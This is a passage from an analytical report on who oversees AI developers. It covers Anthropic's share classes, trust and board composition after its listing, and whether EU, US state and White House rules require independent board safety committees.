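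Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further and says the trust can block important decisions. Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only a right to be notified of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. The article may be referring to the trust's power through the directors it elects, or to terms that Anthropic had not published.

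### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October, lists five classes of stock. In the table, a "general vote" is a vote on ordinary stockholder business, including electing the directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other stockholders | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
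| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Class F gives the founders more votes than all other stockholders combined, however many shares the public buys. Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the arrangement, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes Class F as a single share whose votes the founders cast together if most of them agree. If they can't agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's.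 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore seems to need the support of at least three of the other six founders to control the share's votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have all pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and Class F would let them keep control even after giving away 98 per cent. That is reassuring about their future motives, but for now the people with the most say over three board seats include the chief executive and the president, and all seven have large financial stakes in the company.

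Strategic investors have much less formal power. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 per cent, according to Zinner, but neither can use its Class N shares to vote for a director. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the listing. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

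Those suppliers can still apply pressure through contracts, as Microsoft could at OpenAI. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic might miss if an important model were delayed for a long time.

The listing reduced this danger, because Anthropic raised about $117 billion after costs and Google's remaining commitment fell to $10 billion. But Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion in contractual payments in the twelve months from September 2026, or nearly $6 billion a month. It can afford one delayed model far more easily than a long pause in sales. Zinner points out that the suppliers' rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

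### Who chooses the directors

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board, more than a year before its deadline, but they lost that majority when Jay Kreps left in May. Asked whether the trust really elected a majority, Kingston answered "Kinda". The table combines loops's account of the board in early October with Zinner's description of the rules after the listing, and is accurate only if nobody joined or left in between.

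| Director | Who chose the director before the listing | Who fills the seat now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common stockholders | General vote |
| Daniela Amodei, president | Common stockholders | General vote |
| Yasmin Razavi, venture capitalist | Investors with preferred shares | General vote |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell, former White House official | The trust | The trust |
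| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | The trust | The trust |
| Empty since Kreps left in May | The trust | The trust |

The founders can now decide all three seats that go to a general vote. If Razavi stays, she will depend on the founders for re-election instead of on the investors who first chose her.

One of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If that approval must come from the founders, or from directors they elect, the trust can be sure of only three of the board's seven seats, which is not a majority.

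The trust was meant to make Anthropic's directors more independent, but it also exempts the company from some of Nasdaq's rules on independence. Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" on Nasdaq, where its shares trade. Controlled companies do not need a majority of independent directors, and their executives can help nominate directors and set executives' pay. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The exemption does not cover the audit committee or the independent directors' regular closed sessions.

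Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL names Narasimhan and Liddell as its members. Neither is an Anthropic executive or represents an investor, and both were appointed by the trust rather than the founders. By these tests, the committee is at least as independent of management as OpenAI's. The Reuters report does not describe its powers, so it is unclear whether the committee can stop a release or only give advice. With two members, it could also easily deadlock.

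Expertise is a bigger weakness. Narasimhan has useful experience from years of taking new drugs through safety trials, and Liddell has been a senior finance executive and an official, but neither is a specialist in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The trust once had more of this expertise. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first trustees. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, remains. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. The fifth seat was empty at the time of the listing. The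 prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise.

Trustees do not need to read safety evaluations themselves if they can pick directors who do. Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 crisis, may know better than most researchers how a board can miss a growing danger. But the trust has not picked a specialist as a director either. If Anthropic's staff gave the safety and risk committee a misleading test result, it is hard to see which outside director would notice. The trustees could help by filling the empty board seat with someone who has spent years testing models for dangerous behaviour.

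### A split vote

Suppose that Anthropic plans to release a model on 10 March, but its test results are ambiguous. In this invented example, Narasimhan, Liddell and Hastings want two more months of testing, while the Amodeis and Razavi want to go ahead. The vote is tied three to three because the trust has not filled its fourth seat. A director in that seat would break the tie.

Before the listing, Dario Amodei could have broken a tied vote on whether to release an Anthropic model, because Delaware law probably would not have treated his shares as a conflict of interest. Anthropic adopted a new charter when it listed, so the effect of an empty seat now depends on whether that charter kept the tie-break.

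Without a tie-break, a tied motion fails. The release is then delayed if the executives need the board's approval, but if they may release the model unless the board objects, the launch goes ahead on 10 March. A company that wanted its directors to be able to stop a release would require their approval.

The trustees could end the deadlock by filling the empty seat, but they would have to do it quickly. They left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months, perhaps because they were looking for an unusually good candidate during a busy period, and the delay did no obvious harm. But an executive expecting a close vote in March would know how slow they had been. If the trustees kept two or three candidates ready to serve, they could fill a seat in days.

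The directors the trust appoints might also disagree with the trustees. If Hastings voted for the release and the trustees thought him careless, they could remove him, though probably not before 10 March. They might also not want to, because a director who expects to be dismissed after any vote the trustees dislike is no longer exercising her own judgment. The right to remove directors is therefore more useful against a pattern of carelessness than in a disagreement about a single model.

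### Can anyone overrule the trust?

The original design included what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, which let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained more seats. Anthropic reasoned that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. Critics replied that the trust would have little power in a serious dispute with stockholders if they could abolish it. Critics also worried that Amazon and Google might supply many of the necessary votes, or that a hostile buyer might collect enough shares to abolish the trust and replace the managers with people who cared only about profit.

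Outsiders could not test these worries, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. In early October, loops found that the company's charter allowed stockholders to convert the trust's shares into ordinary ones only with the trust's consent, and inferred that any way of dismantling the trust without that consent must be in the agreement. On 22 October, Bilanz still described the trust's provisions as undisclosed.

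The prospectus gave more detail four days later. Rijo counted 33 exhibits to the filing. If they include the trust agreement, anyone can now read the exact conditions for ending the trust. Otherwise, outsiders have only Anthropic's summary, although a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face expensive lawsuits.

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. His conclusion does not extend to investors. Amazon and Google now have no votes on general matters, and a hostile buyer who acquired every Class A share would have only 49.9 per cent of the general vote. The critics' original fear about investors has therefore become less serious, at least while Class F exists.

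But the people who can overrule the trust now include the executives whom its directors supervise. Suppose the trust's four directors voted to dismiss Dario Amodei because he had hidden a dangerous test result. The other founders could not replace those directors, because the trust elects them, but they could ask employees to join them in overruling the trust. Employees might then be able to bring Amodei back by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back in November 2023.

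Employees might not side with the founders. Many work on safety or joined because of Anthropic's reputation for it, and staff who had seen the hidden test result might support the trust. In that case their votes would protect the trust, because the founders apparently can't overrule it alone. But most employees would not have seen the result, and many would own shares whose price had just fallen. They would probably know the chief executive but not the trustees, and hear his side first.

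The trust's independence depends heavily on details such as the size of the majority needed to overrule it and how long the process takes. If half of the employees could overrule the trust in a weekend, the trustees would hardly dare to challenge a popular chief executive. Requiring 85 per cent and a three-month wait would give the trustees time to publish their reasons and people time to calm down.

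### The lesson of Ben & Jerry's

Jesse Fried, the Harvard professor who criticised how OpenAI's directors got their seats, and his co-author Reiter argue in a paper that a trust works better if stockholders can remove it. Fortune reports that they consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, although neither structure resolves the tension between profit and mission. The main difference is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end its trust, while OpenAI's investors have no such power over the foundation.

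The paper's cautionary example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker whose parent company, Unilever, could not dismiss its independent directors. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states sold investments in Unilever in protest. Unilever still controlled its subsidiary's finances and operations, and in June 2022 it sold the Israeli business to the local manufacturer, which went on selling the ice cream in Israel and in the settlements. The directors sued, a judge refused to block the deal, and the two sides settled that December.

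The directors had cost Unilever's investors money but had not ended ice cream sales in the places they wanted to leave. Their contract prevented Unilever from dismissing them but not from bypassing them. If Unilever could have removed them through a slow and public process, it might have argued with them for longer before looking for a way to bypass them. Investors may also be more willing to fund a company with unusual guardians if they have some protection against foolish ones.

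There is a reasonable argument for having some way to end a trust. No legal design could have forced OpenAI's employees to stay in 2023, so an angry enough group of founders and staff can always defeat a trust by leaving. A formal vote is better than a mass resignation because it sets a threshold, leaves a record and gives the trustees a chance to reply.

But the comparison with Ben & Jerry's is loose. Its independent directors oversaw a subsidiary, and the parent company could sell part of the business without them. Anthropic's trust elects directors of the parent company, so the founders have no higher board through which to bypass it. The trust needs an emergency exit more than Ben & Jerry's directors did because it could do more damage. But it is also harder to bypass, so it has less need of an exit to discourage people from trying.

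The listing has also weakened the argument. Fried and Reiter were writing about a power that belonged to investors, who would lose money if the trustees behaved foolishly. If Mowshowitz reads the prospectus correctly, public investors can't end the trust without the founders, however much money it costs them, but the founders can end it with the employees' help, even if the trustees have done nothing worse than supervise them strictly. The power to remove the trust has therefore become less of a protection for investors against bad trustees and more of a way for founders to escape good oversight.

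The balance will change again as the founders leave. Once Class F ends, public shareholders will fill the three general seats. Directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would need years to replace all three general directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

The prospectus also covers the possibility that the trust loses its shares or that the shares cease to exist. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if the shares went to someone with no commitment to the mission. But Anthropic created the trust in 2023 because it thought such provisions were not enough when only stockholders could enforce them.

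## Do any rules for AI companies require an independent safety committee?

No law in force in December 2026 appears to require AI developers in general to have a safety committee of independent directors. OpenAI must keep its committee because of its promises to two attorneys general, but those promises bind no other company. A European code and a White House accord come closest to a general rule, but both are voluntary. American state laws mostly require developers to publish their safety policies.

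| | Board committee | Independent directors | Independent outside check | Binding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Yes, or another independent body | No test for committee members | Usually, for model evaluations | No, but it is one way to comply with a binding law |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No, but developers must describe how they use third parties | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not | From January 2027 |
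| Illinois's SB 315 | Apparently not | Apparently not | Annual audit from 2028 | From January 2027 |
| White House accord | Yes | "Independent committee", apparently undefined | Yes | No |
| Federal bills | Apparently not | Apparently not | Government evaluations | Not law |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Its drafters call it "a voluntary tool" in a statement published in *AI Act Documents*, and companies may comply in some other way (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). But the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 and still has to obey the Act.

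A company that signs the code must allocate responsibility for systemic risk, which includes assigning someone to oversee how it manages that risk. The overseer can be "the management body in its supervisory function", the EU's legal term for a board when it supervises the executives, or another "suitable independent body". The code presumes that a company has done enough if, among other things, it has given this job to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to an independent council. A small company may give it to a single director.

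A company that wants to be sure of complying therefore has a good reason to set up a committee. But the code has no test for who may sit on it. An investor's representative or a director with $50 million in shares could join. Executives probably could not, since the committee belongs to the board's supervisory side, though supervisors and executives are harder to separate at a company with a single board.

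The code is stricter about managers than about directors. The executive who monitors systemic risk, such as a chief risk officer, must not also run research or product development. This means a head of research could not both build a model and report to the board on its dangers. However, a director whose company was waiting to use the model could sit on the committee that received the report.

### State laws

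California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document describing how they handle catastrophic risks. The framework must cover "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A company could comply without an independent safety committee, for example by explaining that its chief executive makes the decisions.

Under the law, a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that says in its framework that no model will launch without the consent of three independent directors risks a fine if it launches one anyway, while a competitor that never mentioned directors does not. The law therefore gives developers some reason to be vague about their boards.

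SB 53 does more to keep directors informed. Large developers must let staff who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously, and must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director isn't shared with that person. This gives directors a source of bad news that the chief executive doesn't control, though a quarterly report could arrive two months after a launch.

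New York's RAISE Act is similar. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer, draws on both the EU code and SB 53, so one document can probably meet many of the requirements of both.

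States may have avoided rules about boards partly because American courts usually leave a company's internal organisation to the state where it is incorporated, which for many large companies is Delaware. A California law about who may sit on a Delaware company's safety committee would likely be challenged in court. Congress has more freedom to set such rules, and did so for audit committees in 2002 and bank risk committees in 2010.

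### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to four layers of protection: controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

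The operative text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* calls for an "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the teams that run the controls, receive reports from them and from the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems. The committee has no express power to stop a release, although the company could hardly fix some problems without stopping one.

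The two-page accord uses "independent" to describe the committee rather than its members, and apparently doesn't define the word. The American bank rule uses almost the same phrase, probably meaning only that the committee is separate from the board's other committees. A company could use that reading to justify putting its chief executive on the committee. This fits poorly with the aim of checking executives, but the accord isn't law, so a court is unlikely to rule on it.

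The people who signed were executives, including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They promised a committee that would oversee their own work, but only a board can create one. At Google, Meta and Nvidia, the board could give the job to its audit committee, whose members already have to meet the independence rules for listed companies. That would be quick, but those directors joined to check accounts and might spend little time on model safety.

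In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They made a weaker promise about directors. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January 2027 and review whether the company is keeping its promises, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If a company hires its auditor on 30 December and the committee meets on 20 January, the directors will probably have little to read except what the company's own staff have written.

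Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino reports. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Legislators would then have to define "independent".

The bills before Congress in December 2026 mostly rely on government regulators rather than board committees for independent oversight. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside the companies. A regulator with that power would make a developer's choice of directors matter less, as bank supervisors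 do for banks, but none of the three proposals is close to taking effect.

### Independent auditors and independent directors

Illinois's law and the accord's firmest deadline concern auditors rather than directors. Auditors can run tests that directors can't, to find out whether a safeguard works, but they usually have no power to stop a launch. The board may have that power, so a company with an excellent auditor and a deferential board could receive an alarming report and still release the model a month later.

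Auditors also depend on whoever hires them. At a listed American company, the audit committee appoints and pays the outside accountants, so that executives can't punish them for finding a problem. Under the accord's published terms, the company hires its own safety auditor, but the terms don't specify who at the company decides. If the head of product chooses the auditor and a $2 million contract is up for renewal, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Having independent directors choose would make the auditor more independent.

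Developers' written promises about audits are fairly weak. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic had committed to an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had held every required meeting without judging whether its models were safe. None of the twelve developers in the study promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. OpenAI's later agreements with outside assessors are better in this respect.

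### What the companies have written down

The study by Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, also contains the most detailed comparison of developers' promises about board oversight. One criterion was whether a company's safety framework describes a board committee that oversees risk. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment, with 10 per cent for a bare acknowledgement and 25 per cent for a partial, sketchy commitment. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

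OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90 per cent for their board committees. Anthropic scored 25 per cent because its board approved its safety policy and received reports on its models, but the policy named no committee. The other nine developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, scored 10 per cent or less.

The passages behind the two high scores are about the power to make or reverse decisions. OpenAI's framework lets the board "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". Naver's gives the final decision to "the board (or the risk management committee)", which leaves open whether the committee decides anything itself. Neither passage identifies the members. A committee led by the chief executive might therefore have scored just as well, so a score of 90 per cent is not evidence that either committee is independent.

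The scores also don't show whether the committees work. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded what companies had published, and that a company might do much more in private or much less than it promised. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the safety document that its framework had led people to expect. They also suggest that companies with less advanced models may find ambitious promises easier to make, because they face less pressure to carry them out. That could apply to Naver.

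A single criterion can also be misleading in the other direction. Anthropic scored highest on risk governance overall, with 49 per cent compared with 35 for OpenAI and a median of 20. It was the only company with a clear oversight body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the only one with a senior officer dedicated to its safety policy.

Some of the scores are already out of date. The study graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Anthropic's board has since formed a safety and risk committee, which would probably earn more than 25 per cent if the company's policy described its powers. If all six signatories carry out the accord, Google, Meta and Nvidia would also have committees to describe in their policies. A new round of scoring in 2027 would be more useful if it separately graded the rules on who may join a committee, which ties disqualify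 them, and who can remove them.

### Proposals for membership rules, and the objections

Researchers have called for board committees more often than they have specified who should sit on them. In a 2023 survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices. Most of the experts supported nearly every practice on the list, which included a permanent board committee to oversee risk. The list did not specify whether the chief executive or an investor could join the committee. The EU code, which independent experts drafted, does not specify this either. The promises that the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI are more specific, but they restrict only the chair.

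The usual objection to a membership rule is its cost to small companies. Three outside directors at $200,000 a year each would cost $600,000, which a developer with 40 employees might prefer to spend on engineers. The EU code's exception for small companies is a sensible answer. SB 53 instead applies its main duties only to developers that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a start-up could raise $2 billion, train a dangerous model and sell nothing, and the revenue threshold would exempt it. A threshold based on computing alone would cover that start-up, which would have enough money to pay three directors.

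The shortage of qualified people is a more serious problem. If each of the accord's six signatories had a committee of three, they would need 18 people, and competition law would keep most of them from serving at two rivals. The accord also requires each company to find an internal team and an outside auditor, who will come from the same small field. The EU code provides for a similar shortage by letting a company go without outside evaluators if it has searched and can't find anyone qualified.

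But a committee could probably manage with one specialist who understands the tests and two people who know how to question executives, which would reduce the number of specialists needed from 18 to six. A rule could also allow old ties to the company, for example by barring only people who had worked there in the previous three years. Christiano could still have joined OpenAI's committee under that rule.

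The hardest objection to answer is that a committee might exist only on paper. The risk committees that American law required banks to set up had no measurable effect on how much risk the banks took. A board could also satisfy a membership rule by choosing three agreeable people with no ties to the company. A committee's name doesn't show whether it is independent either. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board", but Stelling and colleagues list its members as four managers, including the general counsel.

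A rule could reduce this problem by requiring companies to publish who is on the committee, how often it met, how many releases it reviewed, and how many it delayed. A committee that approved all 20 releases in a year might have been right every time, but outsiders would know to ask about it. A committee that expected the question might review later releases more carefully.
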